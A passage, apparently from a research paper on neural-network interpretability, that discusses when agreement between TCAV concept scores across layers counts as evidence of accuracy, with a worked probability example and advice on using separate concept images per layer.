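This limit holds even if the layers' errors are related. Independence matters for the opposite inference, from agreement to accuracy. Suppose that each of four layers has a 70% chance of giving the right direction, and that both directions are equally likely beforehand. If the errors are independent and all four layers agree, the probability that they are right is

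$$\frac{0.7^4}{0.7^4+0.3^4}=0.97$$

If the layers always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.70 no matter how many of them agree. TCAV studies are often closer to this case, because they use the same concept images for every layer. The "red" CAVs in Elements shared this source of error at every layer.

Repeated runs at one layer estimate the same true score, but separately trained networks may have different true scores, as the reversals between copies of AFNet suggest. Layers of the same network can share a true score or have different ones.

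Two layers have the same true score if the step between them is linear and the later layer's CAV is the earlier layer's CAV passed through that step. In that case, SignalCAVs computed from the same images agree automatically, so their agreement is not evidence that the scores are right. Training the two CAVs on separate sets of concept and random images would make agreement informative, but no more informative than repeating the analysis at one layer with new images.

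When non-linear steps separate the layers, whether they share one true score depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the analyst wants to know how the output responds to stripes in a photograph, each layer's score is an indirect estimate of that response. If two layers' scores then point in opposite directions, at least one is misleading, as with "cross" in Elements. If the analyst wants to know how each layer processes stripes, both scores may be correct, and the lower limit on the error no longer applies.

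Using the same images for every layer is better for measuring differences between layers. But an analyst who wants to treat agreement between layers as evidence that an explanation is right should use separate images for each layer, so that one unrepresentative set cannot skew the scores for every layer.
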